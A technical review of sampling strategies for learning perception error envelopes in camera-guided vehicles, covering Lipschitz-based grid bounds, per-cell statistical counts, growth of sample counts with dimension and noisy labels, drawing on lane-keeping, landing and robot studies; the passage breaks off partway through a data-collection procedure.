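# Where and how densely to sample when learning perception error envelopes

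## What a perception error envelope is and why it is learned from samples

Many automated vehicles use a camera to steer. A neural network turns each image into a few numbers, such as the distance to the middle of the lane, and a conventional controller acts on them. Control engineers have long been able to prove that such a controller keeps a vehicle safe if its measurement errors stay within a known limit, but neural networks come without such a limit. A perception error envelope provides one by giving, for each physical situation of the vehicle, the range in which the network's estimate should fall. Engineers usually obtain the envelope by running the network on labelled examples and fitting a bound around the errors, so the bound depends heavily on which examples they chose.

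### A car that keeps its lane

The running example comes from *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, a 2022 University of Illinois paper by Hsieh, Li and colleagues. They simulated a small electric car on a straight road. The car's *state*, x, consists of the physical quantities that the safety proof tracks: its position along the road, its lateral position y measured from the lane centre, and its heading θ. A network called LaneNet finds the lane-marking pixels in a camera image, and further code fits curves to those pixels to estimate the car's offset d from the lane centre and the angle ψ between the car and the lane. The controller sets the steering angle to ψ + arctan(K·d/v), where v is the speed and K is a fixed gain, and clips the result at the steering limit. The car is unsafe when it is more than 2.0 metres from the lane centre.

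Everything between the scene and the two estimates is the *perception module*, written h(x, e). The e stands for *nuisance variables*: whatever lies outside the state and still changes the estimate, such as sun angle, fog or the number of lanes painted on the road. With f for the car's dynamics and g for the controller, one time step of the system is

x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( h( x(t), e ) ) ).

This is a closed loop, because the new state produces the next image. A bad estimate causes a bad steering command, which puts the car somewhere it would not otherwise have been, and the module may be less accurate there.

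The *perception error* is the difference between the module's estimate and the true offset and angle. An *error envelope* M assigns to each state x a set M(x) of estimates. The module *conforms* at x if h(x, e) lies in M(x) under every condition e for which the designers claim safety. Since M depends only on x, the same set must cover estimates made at noon and at dawn. The set need not be centred on the true value. Hsieh and colleagues found that LaneNet's estimates were biased by different amounts in different parts of the lane, so they fitted the centre of each set by linear regression and drew a ball around it.

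### How a proof uses the envelope

The proof begins by taking the perception module out of the loop and putting M in its place. The next state is then any member of the set

{ f( x(t), g(z) ) : z in M( x(t) ) }.

The envelope replaces explicit models of the camera, the network and the weather, leaving a controller with a noisy sensor, which control theory can handle.

The *reachable set* is the set of all states the system can enter from its permitted starting states. Suppose the car starts 1.0 metre from the centre and the envelope allows offset estimates up to 0.3 metres from the truth. The controller may then receive any value from 0.7 to 1.3 metres. Each value leads to a steering angle, and each angle to a next position, so after one step the car could be anywhere in a small region. Software carries that whole region forward through each later step, rounding outwards so that no reachable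 state is left out.

The last step is to compare the regions with the safety requirement. If none of them extends past 2.0 metres, no sequence of errors within the envelope can take the car out of its lane.

Hsieh and colleagues took a shortcut by looking for an *invariant* instead of following the car through time. An invariant is a set of safe states that the system cannot leave in a single step. They used the set of states from which the car's tracking error (offset and angle combined) does not grow. They then checked the invariant again on the controller's actual C code with CBMC, a program-analysis tool.

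### The two conditions of a perception contract

The proof concerns the system with M in it, and the real car has h. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, state the two conditions that connect them, and an envelope that meets both is a *perception contract*:

- Conformance: for every state in a chosen region and every condition in a chosen range, h(x, e) lies in M(x).
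- Correctness: with M in place of h, the system satisfies the safety requirement.

If both hold, and if the region contains every state the real system can reach, the real system is safe.

Each condition is easy to meet alone. Any module conforms to an envelope that allows every conceivable estimate, but the proof then fails, because a car whose offset reading could be anything might steer anywhere. The proof is easiest when the envelope allows only the exact truth, but no real module conforms to that. Useful envelopes lie in between, and some modules may have none. The simplest candidate is a single error bound for all states. In their survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) judge that such a bound works in fairly stationary surroundings but becomes too restrictive as conditions vary more, which is the reason for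 letting the bound change with the state.

Li and colleagues first fit an envelope that covers a target share of the sampled estimates, then test whether the proof succeeds. If it fails, they split the set of starting states and narrow the range of conditions until it succeeds. Hsieh and colleagues instead start by computing the largest ball that still keeps the car safe, then count how many of LaneNet's estimates fall inside it.

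The count was over 90% in some parts of the lane but close to zero in the middle with the car pointing straight ahead. It was low there, even though a car in mid-lane has the most room for error, because the invariant required that the tracking error never grow. A car with no tracking error breaks that rule at the slightest misreading. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, expect a proof of lane-keeping to tolerate more error in mid-lane than at the edge. They applied a similar rule only when the car was some distance from the centre, and then found contracts that proved the car safe. The room for error at a given state therefore depends on the safety argument used, so a plan for where to measure most carefully has to take account of the proof as well as the module.

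In practice, conformance is rarely complete. Li and colleagues studied a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, using an envelope that contained 92.4% of the sampled estimates. The reachable set they computed with it stayed inside the permitted approach corridor. All 30 further simulated landings also stayed inside the corridor, but one left the computed reachable set, which could not have happened with a fully conformant envelope.

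In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) used the contract in reverse while a simulated car was driving. From each estimate, they inferred the set of true states that could have produced it, then controlled the car as if it were in the riskiest of those states. This preserved safety in 33 of 45 cruise-control scenarios in which perception errors had caused a safety violation. They attributed the other 12 to gaps in conformance.

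### Why the envelope has to come from samples

M(x) is hard to calculate directly from the network's weights because tools that prove properties of neural networks struggle with networks of this size. LaneNet, for example, takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels. Li and colleagues describe their landing pipeline, which combines a network with classical geometry, as well beyond what these tools can handle.

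Even a faster verifier would need a set of images on which to bound the network's outputs. To bound the error at y = 1.0 metre, that set would have to include every image the camera could take from there, with every road surface, shadow and state of the paint, and nobody can specify such a set. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to prove anything mathematically about the sensor, and Astorga and colleagues say that testing can support conformance but no formal proof can establish it.

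The remaining option is to run the module and measure its error. This is simple in a simulator, where we can place the car at a chosen state, set the light and the road, render the image, run the module on it, and compare its estimate with the true value from the simulator. It costs more on a real road, because the car needs a second, more accurate instrument, such as high-grade satellite positioning, to measure the true values. Both methods produce a finite list of states, conditions and errors, which the envelope has to extend to untested states and conditions.

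### Geometric camera models as an alternative

The main exception is a scene simple enough to draw with equations. The edges of a runway, for example, are straight lines between points whose positions on the ground are known. Given the aircraft's position and attitude, the pinhole-camera model (in which every ray of light passes through one point on its way to the image) determines which pixels those lines cross. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) expresses this projection from aircraft position to image as a neural network and joins it to the network that flies the aircraft, so that an existing verification tool can analyse the two together. The result covers every position in the region without sampling.

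This approach is less general. The study uses black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, which Hsieh and colleagues believed to be the largest image input in any closed-loop verification at the time. Each image has 256 pixels, compared with 131,072 for LaneNet. The scene consists of two runway lines without image noise, so it excludes glare, wet asphalt and vehicles on the runway. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the approach gives strong guarantees, but object that building the model takes expertise and that the model fits only one application.

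Later work has widened the method somewhat. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, relied on a property of the geometric model called mixed monotonicity. Roughly, the model splits into parts that only rise and parts that only fall as the aircraft moves, so its values at the corners of a region bound its values everywhere inside. They used this property to design state estimators with certifiable error bounds, and tested them on data from event-based cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole frames. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) covers a road sign as well as runway markings. These objects still have known shapes, unlike a half-worn lane marking in the shadow of a tree.

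Another way to handle the missing formula is to train a network to generate the images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with such a learned surrogate and bounds everything the surrogate can produce from a given set of states. The bounds are sound for the surrogate, but whether it can produce everything the real camera could again depends on data, so the sampling problem now applies to the surrogate.

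### What a sampling plan decides

A sampling plan must specify which region of states to cover, how densely, and under which conditions. In the lane example, the region was every lateral position within 1.2 metres of the centre and every heading within 15 degrees of straight ahead. Hsieh and colleagues left out the position along the road because it made no interesting difference on a straight road. They divided the region into a grid of 40 to 160 cells and tested each cell on at least 300 images, drawn uniformly at random. The conditions were roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn, but not in rain.

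The sampled region has to contain the reachable set, which nobody can compute before the envelope exists, so Li and colleagues start from a crude overestimate. Sampling density is limited by the effort required, which rises steeply with every variable added to the state. The conditions to sample under often have to be chosen by judgement alone. Miao and colleagues, for example, assume that domain experts will name the factors that matter most.

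The samples can then support two kinds of claim. The first is that the error is at most a given amount at every state in a region. The safety proof needs this claim, but samples alone cannot establish it, because the error might jump between them. We must also assume that the error changes smoothly with the state. The second is that the estimate lies inside the envelope in at least a given fraction of draws. This requires only that the draws be random and independent, but it holds only for states and conditions drawn in the same way as the samples. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading this fraction as the probability that the car is safe, because the uniform draws of a test may not resemble the states and weather that a car meets on the road.

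The claim about every state came first, in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (December 2019). Dean, Matni and colleagues considered a car with a dashboard camera and treated its learned perception as a noisy sensor. They bounded the error near each training sample by how fast the error could change with distance, then designed the controller to keep the car close to states it had visited in training. To their knowledge, this was the first such guarantee for a vision-based control system, and it applied to systems with known, linear dynamics.

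The Illinois group took a statistical approach, beginning with the preprint *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), which became the 2022 lane-keeping study. A year later, Astorga and colleagues introduced the term "perception contract". They first applied it only to the correctness condition and left conformance to testing. Li and colleagues extended the method from lane keeping, which has three state variables, to an aircraft with six and a racing drone with twelve. Researchers outside Illinois have since worked on statistical claims too. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which turns a set of observed errors into a bound with a stated confidence. The paper divides the state space into parts with separate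 bounds, so that large errors in one part do not inflate the envelope elsewhere.

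## Sampling on a grid: how spacing and smoothness give a bound

Sampling on a grid measures the perception error only at the grid points. To bound the error between them, we need the *Lipschitz constant*, L, which is the most the error can change per unit of distance in the sampled space. If we know L, we can use a finite set of measurements to bound the error at every state in the region.

### The bound between samples

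Write err(x) for the size of the perception error at state x, and hold the lighting and the scene fixed for now. By the definition of L, the errors at any two states x and x′ satisfy

|err(x) − err(x′)| ≤ L · dist(x, x′).

Now let x′ be a sampled state, xᵢ. The error at x can exceed the measured error at xᵢ by at most L times the distance between them:

err(x) ≤ err(xᵢ) + L · dist(x, xᵢ).

The *covering radius*, ρ, is the greatest distance from any point of the region to its nearest sample. Every state therefore has a sample within ρ, which gives

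err(x) ≤ (largest sampled error) + L · ρ for every x in the region.

The last term is a buffer for what the samples might have missed. Engineers can shrink it by placing samples closer together, but they cannot choose L, which depends on the camera, the scene and the network.

The same argument appears outside robotics. *SurCo* (2022), a paper on combinatorial optimisation, states it as a lemma about prediction. If every point of a region lies within ε/L of some data point, then using the value at the nearest data point as the prediction gives an error of at most ε everywhere in the region. The paper leaves open whether a more sophisticated predictor could achieve the same accuracy with fewer points.

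A more sophisticated method cannot improve the worst-case error bound if it uses only the samples and L. Suppose every sample shows an error of 0.1 metres. An error that grows at rate L with distance from the nearest sample would fit all the measurements and reach 0.1 + Lρ at the state farthest from any sample.

### A worked grid

In the lane-keeping example, lateral position is in metres and heading is in degrees, so we rescale both to run from 0 to 1 over the sampled region before measuring distance. One unit is then 2.4 metres of lateral position or 30 degrees of heading. We measure the distance between two points with the *maximum norm*, which is the larger of the two coordinate differences, because it is the simplest choice for a grid.

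Suppose L is 2 metres per unit and the designers can tolerate a buffer of 0.1 metres. Then ρ must be 0.1 / 2 = 0.05. A sample at the centre of a square cell 0.1 wide covers that cell, because every point in the cell is within 0.05 of the centre in each coordinate. Ten such cells fit along each axis, so the grid needs 10 × 10 = 100 samples. In the original units, neighbouring samples are 0.24 metres apart along one axis and 3 degrees apart along the other.

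If the safety proof tolerates an error of 0.3 metres, the largest of the 100 measured errors can be at most 0.2 metres. If the largest were 0.25 metres, the engineers could halve the buffer from 0.1 to 0.05 metres, which would take 20 × 20 = 400 samples. If any sample has an error above 0.3 metres, a finer grid won't help, and they have to change the module, the proof or the region. Adding a third state variable at the original spacing would raise the number of samples from 100 to 1,000.

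The count also depends on how distance is measured. In straight-line distance, the corner of a cell is 0.05 × √2, or about 0.071, from its centre. If L is still 2 when measured that way, keeping every state within 0.05 of a sample takes 15 cells per axis, or 225 samples. An L estimated with one distance is not valid for another, and rescaling an axis also changes L.

The uniform bound ignores some of the information in the samples, since it adds the full buffer to the worst error found anywhere. An error envelope may vary with the state, so we can apply the sample-by-sample inequality at each x and keep the lowest limit. Take two samples 0.1 apart along one axis, with errors of 0.05 and 0.15 metres. Their limits, rising at 2 metres per unit, meet at an error of 0.20 metres, three-quarters of the way from the first sample to the second. The uniform formula would give 0.25 metres there, and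 more if some other sample had a larger error.

So far we have held the lighting and the scene fixed. If they vary, two images taken from the same state can have different errors. The distance between those two samples is zero, so no finite L can account for the difference. The derivation still works if we treat each varying condition as an extra coordinate and extend the grid over its range.

### Bounds that follow a planned path

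A vehicle following a plan visits only part of its region, so it may not need a bound that covers the worst error across the whole region. In *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022) planned motions for simulated robots that steer by camera. Around each planned path, they computed a *tube*, a region the robot provably stays within if its perception error does not exceed a given bound. They offered three ways to set that bound.

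The *constant bound* is a single number for the whole region. It suits a module whose error is fairly even, but large errors in one small area raise the bound everywhere.

The *distance bound* starts from the planned state x* and adds an allowance for how far the robot has strayed from it:

err(x) ≤ L · dist(x, x*) + min over i of { L · dist(x*, xᵢ) + err(xᵢ) }.

Suppose L is 2 metres per unit, and the plan passes 0.02 from a sample with an error of 0.05 metres. The error bound at that point on the plan is 0.09 metres. At the edge of a tube that extends 0.1 from the plan, it rises to 0.29 metres, even if the true error is constant. A larger error bound also widens the tube, which raises the bound further.

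The *buffered bound* avoids this growth. It is the worst sampled error inside the tube plus a fixed buffer, which is L times R, where R measures the gaps between samples. If the worst sample in the tube has an error of 0.08 metres and the buffer is 0.1 metres, the bound is 0.18 metres across the whole tube. This is tighter than the distance bound in the wide tube, but looser in a tube that extends only 0.02 from the plan, where the distance bound is 0.13 metres.

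Chou and colleagues chose a different bound for each of their three robots:

| Simulated robot | Training samples | Bound used | Estimated constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car among five obstacles | 250,000 | Buffered | L = 0.024, R = 0.69 |
| Flying quadrotor | 140,000 | Constant | 0.008 |
| Arm holding an object | 62,500 | Distance | L = 2.45 |

For the car, the positions of the five obstacles served as extra coordinates alongside position and heading. The distance bound suited the arm because its joint sensors keep it very close to the plan. In 150 runs with the car, 150 with the quadrotor and 100 with the arm, the true state and the estimate always stayed inside the computed tubes. This is encouraging, but the tubes also include worst-case allowances for disturbances and control error, so a perception bound that was somewhat too low could have gone unnoticed.

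### What happens at the edges

The buffered bound is flawed because Chou and colleagues define R as the *dispersion*, the radius of the largest ball that contains no sample and lies entirely inside the region. This radius can be smaller than the distance from a point in the region to the nearest sample. For example, if the region is the interval from 0 to 1 and the only sample is at 0.5, the largest empty ball runs from 0 to 0.5. The dispersion is therefore 0.25, but the point 0 is 0.5 away from the sample.

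This breaks the theorem as written. If the true error is |x − 0.5|, then L is 1 and the error at the sample is zero. The buffered bound then gives a maximum error of 0.25 across the interval, but the error at 0 is 0.5. The definition excludes any ball centred on 0 that reaches the sample, because that ball would extend outside the region. The problem affects only states that are closer to the edge than to their nearest sample.

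The covering radius avoids this problem because it is the largest distance from any point in the region to its nearest sample, whether or not a ball of that radius fits inside the region. In the example it is 0.5, and the bound holds. In the maximum norm, for a box with equal sides such as the rescaled region above, the covering radius is at most twice the dispersion, so doubling a known dispersion is a safe correction. In a long, narrow box, the covering radius can be many times the dispersion.

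A tube has edges too, and near them the covering radius alone is not enough to bound the error. Suppose the same interval has samples at 0.25 and 0.75, with errors of 0.4 and 0, and L is 1. The dispersion and the covering radius are now both 0.25. If the tube runs from 0.3 to 0.76, it contains only the sample with no error, so the buffered bound is 0.25. But the state 0.3 is in the tube and only 0.05 from the sample at 0.25, so its error could be as high as 0.45.

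The maximum therefore has to include nearby samples outside the tube:

err(x) ≤ L · ρ + max { err(xᵢ) : xᵢ within ρ of the tube }.

The repaired bound holds because the nearest sample to any state in the tube lies within ρ of it, so the maximum includes that sample. In the example, the bound is 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65, which is loose but correct.

The flaw may not have affected the published experiments. In the car example, each obstacle position ranges over an interval of width 1, so no ball with a radius above 0.5 fits inside the region, but the reported R is 0.69. Unless Chou and colleagues rescaled the coordinates, either their deliberately high estimate exceeded the dispersion or they calculated the gaps in some other way. They had to estimate R because they placed their samples at random. On a regular grid, the covering radius is known exactly before anyone takes an image.

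### Slopes measured from the training points

Dean and colleagues used a weaker assumption than a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant limits the change in error between every pair of states in a region. They limited it only between a training point and the states around it. For a training point x_d and any x within a radius r of it, their *slope bound* S requires

‖error at x − error at x_d‖ ≤ S · dist(x, x_d).

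They also turned the question around. Instead of asking how large the error might be at a given state, they fixed a tolerable error γ and asked where the bound guarantees it. Lemma 3.1 in their paper answers with a *safe set*, made up of every state within r of some training point for which

(error at x_d) + S · dist(x, x_d) ≤ γ.

If γ is 0.3 metres, S is 2 metres per unit and a training point has an error of 0.1 metres, the safe set extends 0.1 units in every direction from that point, provided r is at least that large. A training point with an error of 0.25 metres contributes a ball of radius 0.025 units, because a larger error leaves less room before the bound reaches γ. The controller has to keep the car inside the union of these balls.

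A slope bound measured from a training point can hold even where the error jumps. Suppose the error is zero near the training point and jumps to 0.1 metres at a distance of 0.5. The error has no finite Lipschitz constant across the jump, but the slope from the training point to the jump is only 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

The difficulty lies in finding S. Dean and colleagues proposed a second round of sampling, with many points packed around each training point, and recorded the steepest slope they could observe, Ŝ. The true S may be steeper, because the worst state may lie between the new points as well. Their Proposition 3.2 corrects for this:

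S ≤ Ŝ · (1 + ε/τ) + L · ε/τ.

Here ε is the covering radius of the second round, and τ is a distance from the training point beyond which the steepest slope occurs. The correction shrinks as ε does, but it contains both L, the constant the slope bound was supposed to replace, and τ, which nobody can observe directly.

With Ŝ = 1.5, ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.05, the formula gives 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 when L is 4, which improves on L. When L is 2, it gives 2.2, which is worse than using L itself, since S can never exceed L. The method can therefore tighten a crude L that somebody already trusts, but it needs that L to start with. It also needs many samples. Covering a radius of 0.1 at ε = 0.01 takes 100 extra samples per training point in two dimensions, or 10,000 images for the 100-point grid above.

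### Where L comes from

Mathematical analysis can sometimes give an upper limit on how fast a network's output changes with its input pixels. But L also covers how the pixels change with the car's state, and there is no usable formula for that on a real road, so in practice engineers have to estimate L from samples.

The simplest estimate of L is the steepest slope between any two samples, which can underestimate L but never overestimate it. If all 100 samples on the worked grid show an error of exactly 0.1 metres, the measured slope is zero everywhere. An error spike halfway between two samples, rising at 20 metres per unit, could still reach 1.1 metres without changing the error at either sample. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, explains that for noisy simulations, data that leave some points unsampled cannot give an upper bound on L, because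 L is a maximum over the whole space. He constructs a lower confidence bound and proves that it approaches the true constant as the number of sampled points grows.

A grid is particularly poor for measuring L because its samples are all at least one cell apart, and any slope between them is an average over that distance. Pairs of samples placed very close together give more information about L. A sensible plan would include some of these pairs, much as Dean and colleagues did in their second round.

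Chou and colleagues used *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maxima, to extrapolate beyond the steepest observed slope. The usual procedure is to draw many batches of random pairs, compute the slope for each pair and keep only the largest from each batch. As the batches grow, the distribution of these maxima approaches, under suitable conditions, one of three known shapes. If the fitted distribution has a finite upper limit, that limit serves as an estimate of L, and adding a margin makes the estimate exceed the true L with a chosen probability.

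That probability is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples, as Chou and colleagues acknowledge. With a finite number, the method extrapolates from the observed slopes. If the error is steep only in a tiny part of the region that no sampled pair hit, the batch maxima will not reflect that steepness. The uncertainty also accumulates, because the safety proof uses several estimated constants. If three independent estimates are each right with probability 0.95, all three are right with probability about 0.86.

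Results for finite samples do exist, but they either demand a lot of data or promise less. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) considers n uniform random samples in a space of k dimensions. The chance that no pair of them reveals a slope close to L is at most

3 · exp(−n · κ · δ^(2k−1)),

where δ sets the tolerance and κ is a constant that depends on k. The worst case is a function that is steepest at a single point, because two samples then have to land near that point, on opposite sides of it. In two dimensions, halving δ takes eight times as many samples for the same assurance.

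*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) needs far fewer samples and allows for bounded noise in the data. With (1/ε) · ln(1/δ) draws, its estimate of L holds for all but a fraction ε of further draws, with probability above 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 300 draws. But a rare steep patch would fall in the remaining 1%, so an L that holds for 99% of draws cannot support a bound meant to hold at every state.

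Even a correct L can be too pessimistic to use, because a single pair of points can push the constant arbitrarily high while the function is almost flat everywhere else (*Functions with average smoothness*, 2020). That paper replaces the worst-case constant with an average one, which works well for predicting typical values. An average is not enough for a safety proof, since the car may drive through the steep patch. The proof can instead use separate constants for separate parts of the region, so that only the steep part needs a fine grid. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) re-estimates local constants at every control step, but for a system's dynamics rather than its perception.

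In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) also let the error bound vary with the state and calibrated it empirically. Their system compresses each camera image into a few numbers that a simple function of the state can predict, then treats the remaining mismatch as a bounded disturbance. They tested it on a simulated car and quadrotor with images of at least 512 by 512 pixels, and on a small wheeled robot. The safety guarantee holds if the calibrated bound covers the mismatch. The controller also steers towards places where the camera is more informative, so a bound that is too low somewhere may draw the controller there. This makes calibration especially important in places where the camera seems informative.

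### Errors that jump

All of the Lipschitz bounds assume that L exists, but it may not exist for a perception module. A network with smooth internal functions changes its output gradually as the pixels change, but LaneNet's output passes through further steps that assign pixels to markings and select which markings to fit a curve through. These choices can change abruptly between one state and the next. If the software switched to the markings of the neighbouring lane, the offset estimate would move by a full lane width, 4 metres in this simulation, even though the car had barely moved.

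Features can also leave the camera's frame. Chou and colleagues saw this with their simulated arm, which had to estimate the orientation of a rubber duck in its gripper. In a comparison run without their limits on where the arm could go, it moved too close to the camera and the duck left the frame. The estimation error rose sharply because the image no longer showed the duck's orientation. A lane marking that leaves the frame as the car turns would have a similar effect.

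Suppose the error jumps by 0.5 metres somewhere in the region. Two samples on either side of the jump give a slope of 5 metres per unit if they are 0.1 apart, and 50 if they are 0.01 apart. The covering radius is half the spacing, so the buffer is 0.25 metres in both cases, and a finer grid does not reduce it. If the estimate of L keeps growing as samples get closer together, the engineers should suspect a jump and stop refining.

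A designer may then be able to split the region. The camera's field of view determines the position and heading at which a marking leaves the frame, so the designer can draw that boundary in advance and bound the error separately on each side. Each side needs its own L and its own covering radius, calculated only from samples on that side. Splitting does not help when the detector drops out while the marking is still in view, because nobody knows where that boundary is.

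*To Do or Not to Do* (2026) instead scores each robot state by multiplying how well the camera can see what it needs by how familiar the image looks compared with the training data. The paper argues that this score has a Lipschitz constant, which its recovery controller needs to keep the robot in states with good scores. The argument works because the visibility term fades out gradually, whereas a yes-or-no test would jump. The smoothness comes from the designers' choice of score, so it implies nothing about how smoothly the perception error varies.

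Image noise causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Two photographs taken from the same spot differ slightly and so do their estimates, and a change in the estimate over zero distance makes the slope infinite. Chou and colleagues assumed noiseless training data to keep L finite, a condition that is easy to meet in a simulator but not with a real camera.

### Counting cell by cell

Hsieh and colleagues divided the state space into cells without assuming smoothness. Each cell was 0.3 metres wide and covered 6, 3 or 1.5 degrees of heading, depending on the partition. They used at least 300 test images per cell, or about 50 for each combination of road type and lighting, so the finest partition, with 160 cells, required at least 48,000 images.

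An optimisation program searches all the states in a cell for the misreading closest to the envelope's centre that would break the safety requirement, then sets the envelope's radius just below the distance to that misreading. In several cells of the finest partition, more than 90% of LaneNet's estimates fell inside the envelope. Each share is measured from 300 random draws, so with a probability of at least 0.9, the true share in a given cell is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one.

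Smaller cells raised the share for two reasons. First, a straight line fits LaneNet's bias better over a short range. Second, the radius has to be safe for the worst state in the cell, so putting that state in a separate cell allows a larger radius for the others. A finer Lipschitz grid instead improves the bound by reducing the buffer for unseen errors. Hsieh and colleagues expected even smaller cells to help further, especially near the lane centre.

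The poor cells in mid-lane disappeared when the tracking error only had to stay below a fixed limit, rather than never grow. Those in two corners of the region remained, where the car is far from the centre and its heading makes matters worse. Testing only on two-lane roads also raised the share, because LaneNet's estimates varied less. A second study, of a farm robot that drives between rows of corn and tobacco, showed nearly the same patterns with up to 400 cells.

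The number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables, so Hsieh and colleagues also tried cells based on the size of the tracking error. They divided the region into four quadrants and each quadrant into eight levels of error, for 32 cells, and found the same weak areas. This kind of partition lets the designer choose the number of levels regardless of how many quantities the module estimates.

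These counts remain valid when the error jumps, whereas a Lipschitz bound does not. If LaneNet switches lanes in one part of a cell, the share of estimates inside the envelope goes down. But the share does not show where in the cell the failures are. If 90% of 300 images are inside the envelope, the other 30 could be scattered evenly or all come from one corner of the cell at dawn. In the second case, a car that entered that corner at dawn would get a bad estimate nearly every time.

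## How the number of samples grows with dimension

A grid with k cells along each of d axes needs k^d samples. With ten cells per axis, that is 100 samples for two variables, a million for six and a hundred million for eight. At 100 images per second, a simulator would render the six-dimensional grid in under three hours and the eight-dimensional one in about 12 days. The racing drone that Li and colleagues studied has 12 state variables, and a grid over all 12 would take more than 300 years.

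A better arrangement of the samples would not help. With every axis rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as before, the points within ρ of a sample in the maximum norm form a cube of side 2ρ, with volume (2ρ)^d. The whole region has volume 1, so the number of samples, n, must satisfy

n ≥ (1 / 2ρ)^d.

A covering radius of 0.05 requires at least 10^d samples, which is the number the grid uses. Adding samples helps less as the dimension grows. Doubling the number of samples shrinks the smallest possible covering radius by 29% in two dimensions and by 8% in eight.

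In this formula, d is the number of variables the engineers sample, and the number of pixels does not appear. Dean and colleagues similarly noted that the number of samples their guarantee needs depends only on the dimension of the state.

### How thinly published datasets are spread

Chou and colleagues drew their training images uniformly at random. The table shows how many points per axis a grid of the same size would have.

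| Simulated robot | Samples | Variables sampled | Points per axis | Samples for ten per axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 250,000 | 3 state variables, 5 obstacle positions | 4.7 | 100 million |
| Quadrotor | 140,000 | 3 state variables | 52 | 1,000 |
| Arm | 62,500 | 3 object angles, 7 joint angles | 3.0 | 10 billion |

The car has the largest dataset, but a grid with that many points would have fewer than five per axis, with neighbouring headings about 25 degrees apart. The buffer for unseen errors was still only about 0.017 (0.024 × 0.69) because the estimated Lipschitz constant was low.

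That estimate also came from random samples, which can easily miss a steep patch in eight dimensions. Suppose the error is steep only in a box that spans a fifth of every axis. The box takes up 1/390,625 of the volume, so 250,000 random draws have a 53% chance of missing it. In two dimensions, a box of the same width would take up 4% of the area and contain about 10,000 of the draws.

Real systems can need fewer samples than the worst case. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) studies a related problem, in which software simulates a system from sampled starting states and estimates the reachable set from the endpoints. In its experiments, the number of samples needed to halve the error grew by a factor of about 1.3 with each added dimension, whereas the number needed to halve a covering radius doubles. Choosing the starting states adaptively improved the convergence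 rate in all three dimensions tested, but the rate still worsened as the dimension grew. These are fitted trends for particular systems, and the paper notes that they are compatible with a worst-case lower bound.

### What noisy labels add

The covering argument assumes that engineers know the true state at every sample. On a real vehicle, the labels come from another sensor, which also has errors. In *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, Dean and Recht (2020) worked out how many samples a vehicle needs in this case. They learned the perception module itself from the noisy labels, then bounded its error at every state in a region.

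They give an example of why a bound on the average error would not be enough. An unstable system moves along a line, and its perception is exact everywhere in an interval except at one point, where it outputs zero, so the average error over the interval is zero. But a reference path can steer the system to that point, where the false reading leads the controller to push it out of the interval. Perception fails everywhere outside the interval, so the system never returns.

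Their module compares a new image with the training images and averages the labels of those that look similar. "Similar" means within a distance γ, called the bandwidth. For a given image, with high probability, the error is at most

L_h · γ + (σ / √s) · (a logarithmic factor).

L_h is the most the position can change per unit of image distance, and σ bounds the noise in the labels. The *coverage*, s, is the sum of the weights of the similar training images, with closer images weighted more heavily. A wide bandwidth brings in images from places farther away, which raises the first term, while a narrow one leaves few labels to average, so more of the noise remains.

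Coverage is where the dimension enters. Let p be the number of state dimensions that affect the image. If T samples are spread evenly, the number within γ of a given image is roughly proportional to T · γ^p. Dean and Recht use a lower bound on coverage that grows as the square root of this quantity, which makes the noise term proportional to σ / (T · γ^p)^(1/4). Setting the two terms equal, and leaving out constants, gives

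γ = (σ⁴ / T)^(1/(p+4)).

The error bound shrinks at the same rate, as does the bound on *suboptimality*, the extra tracking error and control effort compared with a vehicle that has perfect perception. Dean and Recht summarise the result as (noise / T)^(1/(p+4)), but their full statement uses the fourth power of the noise and includes a logarithmic factor.

Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 2^(p+4) times as much data, or 64 times for p = 2 and 1,024 times for p = 6. Halving the noise in the labels has the same effect on the bound as collecting 16 times as much data, so a better reference sensor may be cheaper than more samples. The guarantee also applies only above a minimum T, which grows exponentially with p.

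The 4 in the exponent looks like an artefact of the proof. Under the condition Dean and Recht already place on T, their proof supports a lower bound on coverage proportional to T · γ^p, which they then weaken to its square root. Keeping the stronger bound gives an exponent of 1/(p+2). Halving the error bound would then take 16 times as much data for p = 2 and 256 times as much for p = 6. This is much less data, but the amount needed still grows exponentially with p.

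### Driving a vehicle to evenly spread samples

Outside a simulator, a vehicle has to reach each sampling point under its own control, guided only by the noisy sensor. Dean and Recht give a procedure for systems with known, linear dynamics:

1. Reset the vehicle to somewhere near a fixed starting state. Its exact state can remain unknown.
2. Draw a target uniformly at random from a box in the p dimensions that affect the image.
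3. Calculate a sequence of control inputs that would take the vehicle to the target from the nominal start.
4. Apply those inputs together with a stabilising controller, which uses the noisy sensor to correct the vehicle's course.
5. Record the image and the sensor reading at the end, then repeat.

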